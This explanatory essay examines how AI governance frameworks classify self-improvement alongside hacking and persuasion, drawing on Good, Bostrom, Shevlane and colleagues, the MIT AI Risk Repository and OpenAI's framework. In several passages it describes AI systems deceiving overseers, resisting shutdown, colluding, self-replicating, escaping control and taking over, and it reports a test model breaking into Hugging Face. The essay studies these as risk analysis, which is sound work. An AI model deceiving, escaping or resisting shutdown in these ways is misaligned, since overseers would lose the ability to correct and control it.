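# How AI governance classifies self-improvement among dangerous AI capabilities

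## What counts as a dangerous capability, and where the lists came from

In AI governance, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that raises the chance of mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Misuse means that a person uses the system to cause harm, misalignment means that the system pursues goals its developers and users never intended, and accident means ordinary malfunction. Researchers, AI companies and public bodies all keep lists of such capabilities. These lists matter because a company writing a frontier safety framework (a published policy stating which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them) has to decide which capabilities to include before it can test for them.

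Most entries on the usual lists of dangerous capabilities harm people in obvious ways. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can hurt the patients, and one that can talk people out of their savings can ruin them. Many of the same lists include self-improvement, which means an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes its own successors more capable. Unlike the other capabilities, self-improvement has no direct victim. Experiments finish sooner, and the next model arrives earlier or works better, which is roughly what every AI company is trying to achieve. Its inclusion alongside hacking and persuasion has a lot to do with who drew up the lists and what they wanted them for.

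### One model, five terms

Suppose a developer trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software. An engineer gives it a web server's code, and an hour later the model reports a bug that would let an outsider read the server's memory.

Finding a software bug is a capability, something a model can do. Finding it harms nobody by itself, and many security teams would pay for it. Propensity is what a model tends to do, such as looking for flaws in systems no one asked it about or writing working attack code for any stranger who asks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its testing programme on this distinction. It proposes that developers measure how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and, separately, how inclined it is to do so. Propensity tests would check, among other things, whether the model resists shutdown and whether it can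 be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against human interests.

Harm is the resulting effect on people, and it must be very large to count for these lists. Shevlane and colleagues defined "extreme" as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also included disruption of the social and political order, such as war between states, the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, or a significant erosion of public discourse. Erosion of public discourse is much less drastic than the other examples, and including it allows persuasion to count as a dangerous capability.

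Between the capability and the harm there has to be a story. A threat model is that story told step by step: a criminal group gets access to the flaw-finder, the model finds a hole in software that thousands of hospitals run, the group writes an attack before the vendor can issue a fix, and the hospitals lose their systems in the same week. The point of spelling it out is that somebody can then object to a particular step. (Perhaps the vendor runs the same model and patches the hole first.)

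A capability threshold is a stated level of a capability at which a framework requires added safeguards or a halt. For example, "finds software flaws" would not work as a threshold because a student can do that. "Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help" would work better because testers could set up such systems and test whether the model can break into them.

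As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues argued, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. A model's good behaviour therefore doesn't affect how the developer classifies it. It matters later, when the developer decides whether to release the model and has to show strong controls against misuse and strong evidence of good behaviour. This is a harsh rule, but there is a case for it. Shevlane and colleagues noted that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause harm on this scale often fail. Many people want to cause such harm but lack the means, so a model that could provide the means deserves attention even if it behaves well.

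### Four things that go by one name

Writers use "self-improvement" and similar terms for at least four different things. The flaw-finder can illustrate all of them.

AI research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, with or without human direction. If the flaw-finder also proves good at debugging training code, and this lets the lab finish its next model in March instead of June, the lab has automated some of its research, even if people directed every step.

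Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each generation of AI builds a better one with little or no human work. It requires extensive automation, but a lab can be highly automated without having this loop, as long as people still choose the problems and judge the results.

Self-replication is an AI system copying itself and obtaining the resources to keep the copies running. The flaw-finder would be self-replicating if it used a bug it found to get out of the developer's network, installed itself on rented machines and earned the money to pay for them. The copies would be no smarter than the original, so a test of whether a model can self-replicate does not measure whether it can speed up research.

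Learning during use is the most ordinary of these. The flaw-finder keeps notes on a customer's code and does better in its second week than in its first. This doesn't produce a new model, and the improvement is lost if the customer deletes the notes.

The word "self" causes much of the confusion, because a model that helps train its successor improves another system and leaves itself unchanged. As a category label, "self-improvement" mostly means automating AI research, with recursive self-improvement as the extreme case that people worry about most.

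### Good's intelligence explosion

The extreme case, rapid machine takeover, was described first, by decades. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, starts its account of the idea with Alan Turing, who in 1951 described ways intelligent computers might learn and improve. Turing thought it would not take them long to surpass human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a more specific mechanism, in which machines design machines, and in 1965 he named it an "intelligence explosion".

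Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

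The argument depends mostly on the definition of the machine. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task is by definition better at designing machines, but this leaves open the interesting question of how anyone would build one. "Unquestionably" is too strong for the last step, which also needs an unstated premise that each round of improvement leaves the next one within reach. If each gain were much harder to achieve than the one before, better machines would go on designing better machines, but progress would still level off.

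The passage appears under the heading "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", and Good was not listing hazards either. Much of the paper concerns a theory of how the brain represents meaning and memory, which Good thought the builders would need. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

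The danger, then, is that Good's proviso fails and the machine is not docile. This failure is now called loss of control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project that organises test evidence for the European Union's code of practice on AI, defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, correct or shut down a model, and lists it under its own heading, separate from cyber offence. Good's argument links loss of control to skill at design, which makes the machine powerful, but treats whether people can still steer the machine as a separate question.

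### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea side by side with hacking in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked what an AI system far beyond human ability could do if, for some reason, it wanted to take control of the world. The answer includes a table of six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives each one with its use to such a system:

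- intelligence amplification, to bootstrap its own intelligence
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and get past opposition
- social manipulation, to escape human control, win support and steer what people do
- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and again to escape
- technology research, to create military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, to earn the money that a takeover would cost

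Bostrom included capabilities that would be useful to a single agent that wants power. Intelligence amplification and hacking both meet that test, which resolves the puzzle about self-improvement in this setting. Economic productivity also meets it, though no one would call it dangerous in a human worker.

On the reading group's account, a power must also substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization to count as "super". The flaw-finding system could outperform any individual security researcher and still not qualify.

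Amplification has a special place among the six superpowers because an AI can use it to acquire the others. Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. The AI then becomes the main force in its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. Next, it plans in secret and escapes if it needs to. Finally, it acts in the open. During the explosion, the AI may acquire whichever superpowers it lacked at the start. If it had strong research skills but no social skills, for example, it might build the social skills. Amplification can also give it the ability to hack, which it can use to get computers and money. This makes amplification an early example of a risk multiplier, a capability that causes harm mainly by making other dangers arrive sooner or grow larger.

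All of this assumes that more intelligence brings more power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed that in a review of the book, which the reading group quoted. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase had occurred before humans appeared and had produced no such effect. A supercomputer might compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but without the dominance that people have over mice. This objection is a problem for amplification but not for hacking, because breaking into a bank's computers gives the intruder something immediately, while extra intelligence still has to be turned into power.

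### The 2023 list

Shevlane and his twenty co-authors were responding to a more practical problem, which was that developers already tested their models for bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text, but had very few tests for harm on an extreme scale. They listed nine capabilities for evaluators to look for, in a table they described as non-exhaustive. The right-hand column below pairs each capability with the nearest of Bostrom's superpowers. The pairings are rough, and a resemblance does not show that Shevlane and his co-authors borrowed from Bostrom.

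| Capability | What Shevlane and colleagues include under it | Nearest superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; evading detection inside a network; slipping subtle bugs into code | Hacking |
| Deception | Constructing believable falsehoods, predicting their effect, keeping track of what to withhold; impersonating a human | Social manipulation |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shaping beliefs, even towards untrue ones; promoting narratives; getting people to do what they otherwise would not | Social manipulation |
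| Political strategy | The social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence | Strategizing |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones, such as a bioweapon | Technology research |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles and to new settings | Strategizing |
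| AI development | Building new AI systems from scratch; adapting existing models; making AI developers more productive | Intelligence amplification |
| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and deployment apart; knowledge of itself and its surroundings | None |
| Self-proliferation | Breaking out, earning money, buying computing power, running other AI systems, copying out its own code and weights | Hacking and economic productivity |

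The table lists self-replication, under the name "self-proliferation," as a separate capability from AI development.

The full wording of the AI development row is narrower than its name and has three parts. The model could build entirely new AI systems, including dangerous ones. It can adapt other models to do better "on tasks relevant to extreme risks". And as an assistant, it could significantly raise the productivity of people building "dual use" AI capabilities, which can serve both harmful and good purposes. In each part, the danger comes from another system that the model helps create or improve, and there is no mention of a self-improvement loop or an intelligence explosion. The bar is also far lower than the earlier one of outdoing the rest of civilization. A very good assistant could qualify under the third part even if people ran every experiment.

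Shevlane and colleagues gave two kinds of reason for the nine capabilities they listed, but did not use AI development as an example of either. Most of the nine are offensive capabilities, useful for exerting influence or threatening security; their examples were persuasion, cyber-offense and weapons acquisition. Some would help a misaligned system evade human oversight, and their example was situational awareness. They left out many generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, while granting that these could also matter for offense and evasion. Skill at training neural networks seems at least as similar to web browsing as to assembling a bioweapon.

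The best defence of the entry is probably another point in the same paper. According to the paper, the riskiest scenarios would combine several dangerous capabilities, and a model that lacks one might get it from its user, hired workers or another AI system. A model that can build AI systems can fill its own gaps. For example, if the flaw-finding model is bad at persuasion, it can train another model that is good at it. Web browsing doesn't give a model this ability. Bostrom gives amplification a special place for a similar reason, but the argument here applies at far lower levels of ability. It does, however, make the danger of AI development depend on the danger of whatever gets built.

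Shevlane and colleagues also set aside structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because tests on a model reveal less about them. One common worry about automating AI research is that AI will advance too fast for the institutions meant to oversee it. That looks like a structural risk. If so, the paper lists the capability as dangerous but leaves one of the main reasons for fearing it out of scope.

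### From a paper to policies and databases

Google DeepMind (2023) announced the paper as joint work with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit that was then testing models for dangerous abilities) and several universities and policy institutes. Besides listing dangerous capabilities, the paper proposed using test results in risk assessments, which would inform or even bind a company's decisions about training, release and security. It recommended that a company delay a training run, or pause one already under way, if the results were worrying enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each went on to publish a frontier safety framework along these lines, and OpenAI's has a category called AI Self-improvement alongside cybersecurity.

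It is harder to say how much the paper influenced the companies. People from all three had signed it, and the companies' lists closely resemble the paper's. But the paper may mostly have recorded what the signatories' colleagues already believed in 2023.

The 2023 list's influence on the MIT AI Risk Repository is easier to trace because the wording is nearly the same. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,725 risks from 74 documents into 24 kinds. They define one kind, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", by listing eight of the nine 2023 entries, omitting only long-horizon planning. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) then gave 272 experts the same definition and asked them how severe the risk was.

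Shevlane and colleagues wrote a checklist for testers, so its items could be varied as long as each was worth testing. In the repository they became a class in a taxonomy, which suggests that they have something in common. The repository's definition also lists "AI development" without the sentences that had tied it to dangerous systems later on. An expert reading only those two words might picture a helpful coding assistant or Good's intelligence explosion, which call for very different ratings.

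### Four views of where self-improvement belongs

The simplest view is that every capability that could enable mass harm, including self-improvement, belongs in one class, however the harm comes about. A stricter view, exemplified by OpenAI's framework, is that a category must pass fixed tests, such as whether the harm would be severe and whether anyone can measure the capability. Others hold that self-improvement is fundamentally a loss-of-control risk, and that it should be grouped with the other ways people might lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down AI systems, separately from cyberattack and persuasion. And some think that capabilities are the wrong thing to classify, because one can conclude little from what a model can do without knowing what it tends to do, who is using it and for what.

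## The view that every capability that could enable mass harm belongs in one class

The model's skill at finding flaws could harm a hospital in at least three ways: through misuse, misalignment or accident. A criminal could ask the model for a way into the hospital's network. The model could pursue goals of its own, escape its developer's control and break in to take over the machines. Or a well-meaning engineer could set it to check the hospital's systems, and it could crash the server behind the intensive-care monitors while probing for weak spots.

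The best argument for one broad class is that the same ability, such as bug-finding, can lead to mass harm by three routes, including misuse and misalignment. A developer tests a model before anyone knows who will use it or how it will behave in unfamiliar settings, but the developer can still test for the ability that all three routes share. A developer who sorted dangers by route would have to put bug-finding in three classes, and the people working on misuse might assume that the people working on misalignment were watching it.

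Self-improvement fits this argument well. A model that is good at training other models could help a criminal build a specialised malware writer. A misaligned model could train its successor to share its goals. Even without malicious intent, an automated research pipeline could introduce a fault into the next model that goes unnoticed because no person read the code. Anyone who tracks hacking skill because it can cause harm in several ways has the same reason to track skill at AI research.

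The argument would also put planning and reading comprehension in the class, since they too serve all three routes. The class therefore needs a more precise boundary than "could enable mass harm". The fullest attempt to draw one is subdomain 7.2 of the MIT AI Risk Repository, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

### Building the repository

Slattery and colleagues wanted a common frame for comparing existing lists of risks, because people use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't watch its citizens.

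So they collected lists. Database searches, citation trails and early suggestions from experts gave them 17,288 unique records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that chose which records to show next based on reviewers' earlier decisions, and stopped when more screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Further recommendations, up to December 2025, added another 31, for a total of 74. They copied the 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording as far as they could.

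Slattery and colleagues limited their repository to documents that propose a broad classification of AI risks. They excluded work on a single category of risk, so a paper wholly about automated AI research would not have qualified. The repository's material on self-improvement therefore comes from documents that list AI risks in general.

They then sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, which involves taking an existing classification, trying to code the risks with it, changing it where they don't fit, and repeating. For kinds of harm, they started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Many of the risks that didn't fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves. The final version has a seventh area for these, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which includes dangerous capabilities alongside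 misalignment, unreliable performance and opaque decision-making. Dangerous capabilities are slightly out of place there, because a model that hacks well is not failing at anything.

### Two ways to sort a risk

The repository has two taxonomies because some of the lists described how a risk comes about, while others described what kind of harm or hazard it is.

The causal taxonomy deals with how a risk comes about. It has three parts, and a coder gives each risk exactly one value for each part:

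- Entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action.
- Intent: whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether it happens before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" value for risks that are mixed or unclear. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm or hazard into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains. Coders could place 86% of the risks in the causal taxonomy and 87% in the domain taxonomy.

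Self-improvement has moved from being classified as a cause of danger to being classified as a dangerous capability. Slattery and colleagues started their causal taxonomy from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of pathways to dangerous AI, which included systems that *become* dangerous through recursive self-improvement. Over three rounds of revision, they replaced the pathways with entity, intent and timing, which have no category for self-improvement. "AI development" now appears in the domain taxonomy as something dangerous that a system can do. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they call for different responses. Someone who sees self-improvement as a cause will want to know what the improved system can do, while someone who sees it as a capability can test for it directly.

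Slattery and colleagues coded 62% of risks as arising after deployment and only 13% as arising before it. They took deployment to mean that end users, not just developers, are using a product, so a company that uses an unreleased model for its own research is still in the pre-deployment stage. They warned that too much attention to what happens after deployment could hide threats from development itself, and automated research inside a company may well be one of those threats.

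### Subdomain 7.2, item by item

The definition of 7.2 has three parts. The first is deliberately wide and covers systems that "develop, access, or are provided with" the capabilities. In a longer description, Slattery and colleagues explain that designers may build a capability in, it may emerge unpredictably in training, a system may pick it up from its surroundings (through tools, for instance), or a user may supply it. A model with modest research skills would count if someone connected it to good enough tools for training models.

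The second part names eight capabilities, all from Shevlane and colleagues' list: deception, weapons development and acquisition, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, cyber-offense, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. The longer description mostly keeps the 2023 meanings and gives a few examples. A persuasive system might get people to sign property over to entities it controls, and one skilled at cyber-offense might hack military hardware and commandeer weapons.

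The repository calls self-improvement "AI development." Its longer description of the class limits this to building new dangerous models or making existing ones more destructive, so a model that helped a company finish an ordinary coding assistant three months early would not obviously qualify. The short definition has no such limit. It also omits strategic planning, which the longer description includes, so the class has eight items in the short definition and nine in the longer description.

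The third part shows the broad view most clearly, because it covers mass harm whether it comes from "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system". Slattery and colleagues also agree with Shevlane and colleagues that the worst scenarios probably need several capabilities together, which further favours keeping those capabilities in one class.

### Coding "a model automates AI research"

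A strict coder might exclude this statement. Slattery and colleagues define a risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI, and they discarded 87 entries that did not meet the definition. One was a heading about regulation that did not explain how regulation was a risk. Automating research is an occurrence, but nothing in the statement shows why it would be unfortunate.

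A coder might accept the statement as a risk because it came from a list of risks. The entity would then be AI, because the model does the automating. Intent would have to be "other", because the statement describes no harm that anyone could have expected or failed to expect. Timing would also be "other", because the model might be working inside the company that built it or customers might be using it. In the domain taxonomy, the statement would go under 7.2, which names AI development.

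A few more words change the answer. The codes below follow from the published rules, though another coder might dispute some of them.

| Statement | Entity, intent, timing | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| A model automates AI research | AI, other, other | 7.2, dangerous capabilities |
| A criminal group uses a model to train a better malware writer | Human, intentional, post-deployment | 4.2, cyberattacks and weapons |
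| A model at work on its successor secretly trains it to share goals that the developers never chose | AI, intentional, pre-deployment | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals |
| Automated research produces new models faster than regulators can write rules for them | Other, unintentional, other | 6.5, governance failure |

The second statement goes to 4.2 because that subdomain covers people using AI systems to develop cyber weapons, including malware. The third goes to 7.1, which covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. Slattery and colleagues' longer description of 7.1 includes a misaligned system that notices when no one is watching, deceives and persuades people into giving it resources, and then uses those resources for "self-improvement" and self-replication so that it can resist shutdown. The fourth goes to governance failure, where they discuss how slowly rules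 follow the technology.

All four statements are about automated AI research, but only the vaguest stays in 7.2. This is a problem for the broad view, because the class is supposed to include a capability regardless of how it could lead to harm. A statement that names a single route to harm usually fits better in another subdomain, so the statements left in 7.2 mostly name several routes or leave the route open.

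The repository's causal codes can also fail to show how a capability would lead to harm. Its table of documents lists the risks from Shevlane and colleagues' paper only as intentional and caused by AI. One might have expected some human causes too, because the paper's rule of thumb assumes misuse or misalignment.

### One label for each risk

Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks span several of their domains, and give AI-generated disinformation as an example because it is both misinformation and misuse. Their coders still put each risk in the single most relevant category.

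They present this as a coding rule, and it follows from their aims for the repository. They complained that many earlier taxonomies were comprehensive but let risks spread across categories. They also wanted to compare frameworks, which is easier when each risk counts once. They could report, for example, that the average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains and that only 3% of frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems. They told coders to classify each risk as the original authors presented it, without guessing what those authors meant. This is fair to the original authors, but it makes the label depend on wording, as the four statements show.

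Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the structure trades some precision for breadth and can't record how risks interact. That is a large loss for self-improvement, because much of the concern is about its effect on other risks. It is also unclear whether the labels are reliable. One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where that seemed useful, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. Counting the entries in 7.2 to gauge how much experts worry about self-improvement would miss every worry coded under a neighbouring category.

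### What 272 experts thought of the class

The most prominent use of the class so far is a survey that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all.

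Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 depending on the risk. For each risk they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, for example. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable that has no price, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. (A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between the top two levels. Pilot testers had found the original bar for catastrophe too low, and the researchers raised it without moving the level below.)

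They did this once for each of two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new AI-specific safeguards. In the other, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

Of the study's top five risks by severity, experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe by 2030. Under business as usual, their average estimate was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), compared with 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) for weapons and cyberattacks, the study's short name for subdomain 4.2. With pragmatic mitigations, both estimates fell to 12%.

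These startling numbers are easy to overinterpret. The interval of 17% to 26% describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not about the true chance of catastrophe. The half-point gap between the two risks is not meaningful. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, and they note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also cite earlier forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The stricter threshold explains some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

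The overlap between 7.2 and 4.2 makes the pair even harder to interpret. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say they meant weapons and cyberattacks to cover harms that need a person to use AI as a weapon, and dangerous capabilities to cover harms that could happen through any of misuse, misalignment or accident. They concede that the two overlap in practice, and that an AI helping someone to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Adding 21.5% and 21.0% therefore doesn't give a 42.5% chance of catastrophe from one or the other. If every catastrophe the experts had in mind counted under both headings, the combined chance would be little more than 21.5%.

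### Why 21.5% is not a figure for self-improvement

The experts gave one number for eight capabilities combined, so readers cannot work out the share for AI development.

The survey's total of 21.5% is compatible with a risk from AI development anywhere from 0% to 21.5%. If each of the eight capabilities independently had the same chance *p* of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, which equals 0.215 when *p* is about 3%. If AI development contributed nothing and the other seven shared the risk equally, each would need a chance of only about 3.4% to produce the same total. AI development could also have a part in every catastrophe that the experts imagined.

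The independence assumption is also false, because one catastrophe can involve several capabilities. If a model helps build a better hacking model, which then brings down a power grid, the catastrophe involves both AI development and cyber-offense. The shares calculated for each capability would therefore overlap and could add up to well over 21.5%. To learn anything about self-improvement, Saeri and colleagues would have needed to ask respondents how much lower the chance of catastrophe would be if AI systems could not speed up AI research, which they did not do.

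The experts also may not have had self-improvement in mind. They saw the short definition, which lists "AI development" sixth, between cyber-offense and situational awareness. One expert said the danger would persist despite safety measures because the potential for catastrophic *misuse* would remain. Someone thinking mainly of bioweapons could say that and give a high rating without considering automated research.

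The drop to 12% has the same limitation. Some of the mitigations experts pictured might work on one capability and do nothing for another. For example, faster software patching would limit cyberattacks but wouldn't slow down a model that trains other models. Saeri and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the drop was large because experts thought the danger could be addressed or because the starting figure was high and had further to fall.

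The researchers acknowledge that their broad categories may have hidden important distinctions. They say finer categories would have asked too much of participants, who already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios, along with the vulnerability of 14 sectors and the responsibilities of various actors. That is a good reason to ask about several capabilities together. They suggest that later work examine the highest-priority categories in more detail, and dangerous capabilities would be an obvious place to start.

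### What large companies disclose

In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues applied the same 24 subdomains to companies' public statements. They selected the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900, then gathered 539 documents, mostly annual reports, sustainability reports and statements of AI principles. A language model coded passages that mentioned AI, and human reviewers decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. Recognising that a risk existed or was relevant counted as acknowledgement, even if the company described no response.

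Only 4 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and none of the 100 in the random sample did. The estimate for the largest 1,000 companies is 0.4%, though the upper end of the interval is 3.1%. Three of the four were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. Discrimination was acknowledged by 41 of the largest 100. Across all the risks, the researchers found no correlation between how severe the Delphi experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. They call dangerous capabilities one of three blind spots, along with competitive dynamics and the concentration of power.

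For most large companies that seems right, though unsurprising. A supermarket chain has little reason to discuss whether its AI system can copy itself. The companies that matter most here build general-purpose models, and the study provides less evidence about them. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Saeri and colleagues also excluded model cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models, because they were interested in how companies govern AI as a whole. A developer that reported its tests for dangerous capabilities only in a model card would therefore appear not to have reported them.

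The overlap with 4.2 affects these figures too. Of the 100 largest companies, 35 acknowledged the risk of weapons and cyberattacks (4.2), more than any other risk except discrimination. Cyber-offense is also one of the eight capabilities in 7.2, but a bank's warning about AI-assisted hacking counts under 4.2 because it describes people using AI as a weapon. The 7.2 count therefore leaves out some acknowledgements of these capabilities. The gap between 35% for 4.2 and 4% for 7.2 reflects where the taxonomy draws its line as well as what companies are willing to discuss.

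That line is hard to apply consistently. When pairs of human coders in the study labelled the same passages, they agreed only moderately on which risks were present. Their average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical sets of labels and 0 means none in common. (If one coder marked a passage as cyberattacks and fraud and the other marked only cyberattacks, the score would be 0.5.) These scores cover all 24 risks, so agreement on 7.2 could be better or worse. *Unmitigated?* nevertheless describes the subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive, which is hard to reconcile with the repository paper's statement that its domains are not.

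The repository, the Delphi study and the company study share a core group of authors, and both studies took the class from the repository. The studies show that people can use the class to run a survey or code an annual report, but they are not independent evidence that its eight capabilities belong together. The company study reveals even less about self-improvement than the Delphi study, because a company could have received its mark for dangerous capabilities by mentioning any one of the eight.

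## The view that a category must pass fixed tests

When a company adds a capability to its frontier safety framework, it has to test its models for that capability and have safeguards ready if a model turns out to have it. This takes far more work than adding a line to a taxonomy, so some people want the framework's list to be short. They can accept that persuasion or long-term planning could contribute to a catastrophe, but they argue that a company can do careful work on only a few capabilities at once. In their view, a framework should include a capability only if it has a specific threat model and tests that can show when a model has reached the dangerous level.

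The second version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires a capability to pass five tests before it becomes a "Tracked Category". The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI decided that self-improvement passed the tests and that persuasion, which had been on its 2023 list, did not.

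### What a category costs

OpenAI keeps a threat model for each Tracked Category, and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, has to approve it. Staff then write capability thresholds and build tests for them or use existing ones. They decide in advance which scores would be worrying, then run automated tests before every covered release. If the advisory group is unsure after seeing the results, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or a study in a biology laboratory.

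The tests are supposed to show the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens would look safe only because it refuses, so testers need a version that almost never does, and the company may have to build one specially. OpenAI's biological tests, which domain experts wrote, cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release, and include troubleshooting in the laboratory. Those tests don't help measure hacking, so a company that adds a category needs new experts and new questions, and its reviewers have to check the results again for each major model.

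When a model crosses a threshold, the company also has to build safeguards, measure how well they work and write up the evidence before release. This can delay other work and use a lot of computing power, as OpenAI found in 2026. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Early results then suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that this led to a two-week pause in some training, substantial engineering work and delays to research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine",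 but an added 20% is a sixth of the new total.

These figures are an imperfect guide to what another category would cost. The new monitors check for data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards, all of which matter well beyond cybersecurity, so a company that already had the monitors could add a category without paying for them again. The cost argument is stronger for tests, because each category needs its own.

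### The five tests

OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could produce the same outcome without frontier AI, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as the point of comparison.
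- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would put it right.

"Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

In the case of the flaw-finding model, the story about the criminal group and the hospitals is the causal pathway. Testers can measure the skill by giving the model well-defended systems to break into. If thousands of hospitals lost their computers in the same week, thousands of people could die, and the deaths would begin immediately. "Net new" is the hardest test to pass, because criminals were attacking hospitals before frontier models existed. To pass it, the model would have to increase the scale of the attacks or the range of people who could carry them out, for example by letting three amateurs disable more hospitals than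 a large gang could have in 2021.

OpenAI compares each model with a fixed 2021 baseline, so small advances add up across models. If it compared each model with the one before, every advance might look too small to count as new.

OpenAI's definition requires fewer deaths than the one Shevlane and colleagues gave in 2023, but it omits disruption of the social and political order, the clause that had allowed persuasion onto their list. A model that swung a national election would not meet OpenAI's definition unless the result also killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

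The last test excludes most slow harms. A capability that did damage gradually over ten years would fail the test if governments could still reverse the damage in the ninth year, however large the total. This makes sense for a policy about what to do before release, since society can respond to a slow harm while it is happening, provided it notices in time.

Applying the five tests takes judgement. OpenAI calls the process a "holistic risk assessment", and the definitions set no thresholds for how many steps a plausible causal pathway can have or how closely an evaluation must track a harm. Two careful people could apply all five tests and disagree. OpenAI's own staff and leaders apply them, although they may take advice from academics, industry bodies and governments. Written criteria still have an advantage over a bare list of categories, because an outsider who thinks that OpenAI has left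 out a serious danger can ask which test it failed.

### Capabilities that fail a test

If a capability fails the tests but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, OpenAI can make it a "Research Category" instead of dropping it. For Tracked Categories, OpenAI measures the capability at each covered release and prepares safeguards. For Research Categories, it mostly promises further study. It undertakes to develop the threat models, improve the measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The advisory group reviews the results and can recommend changes.

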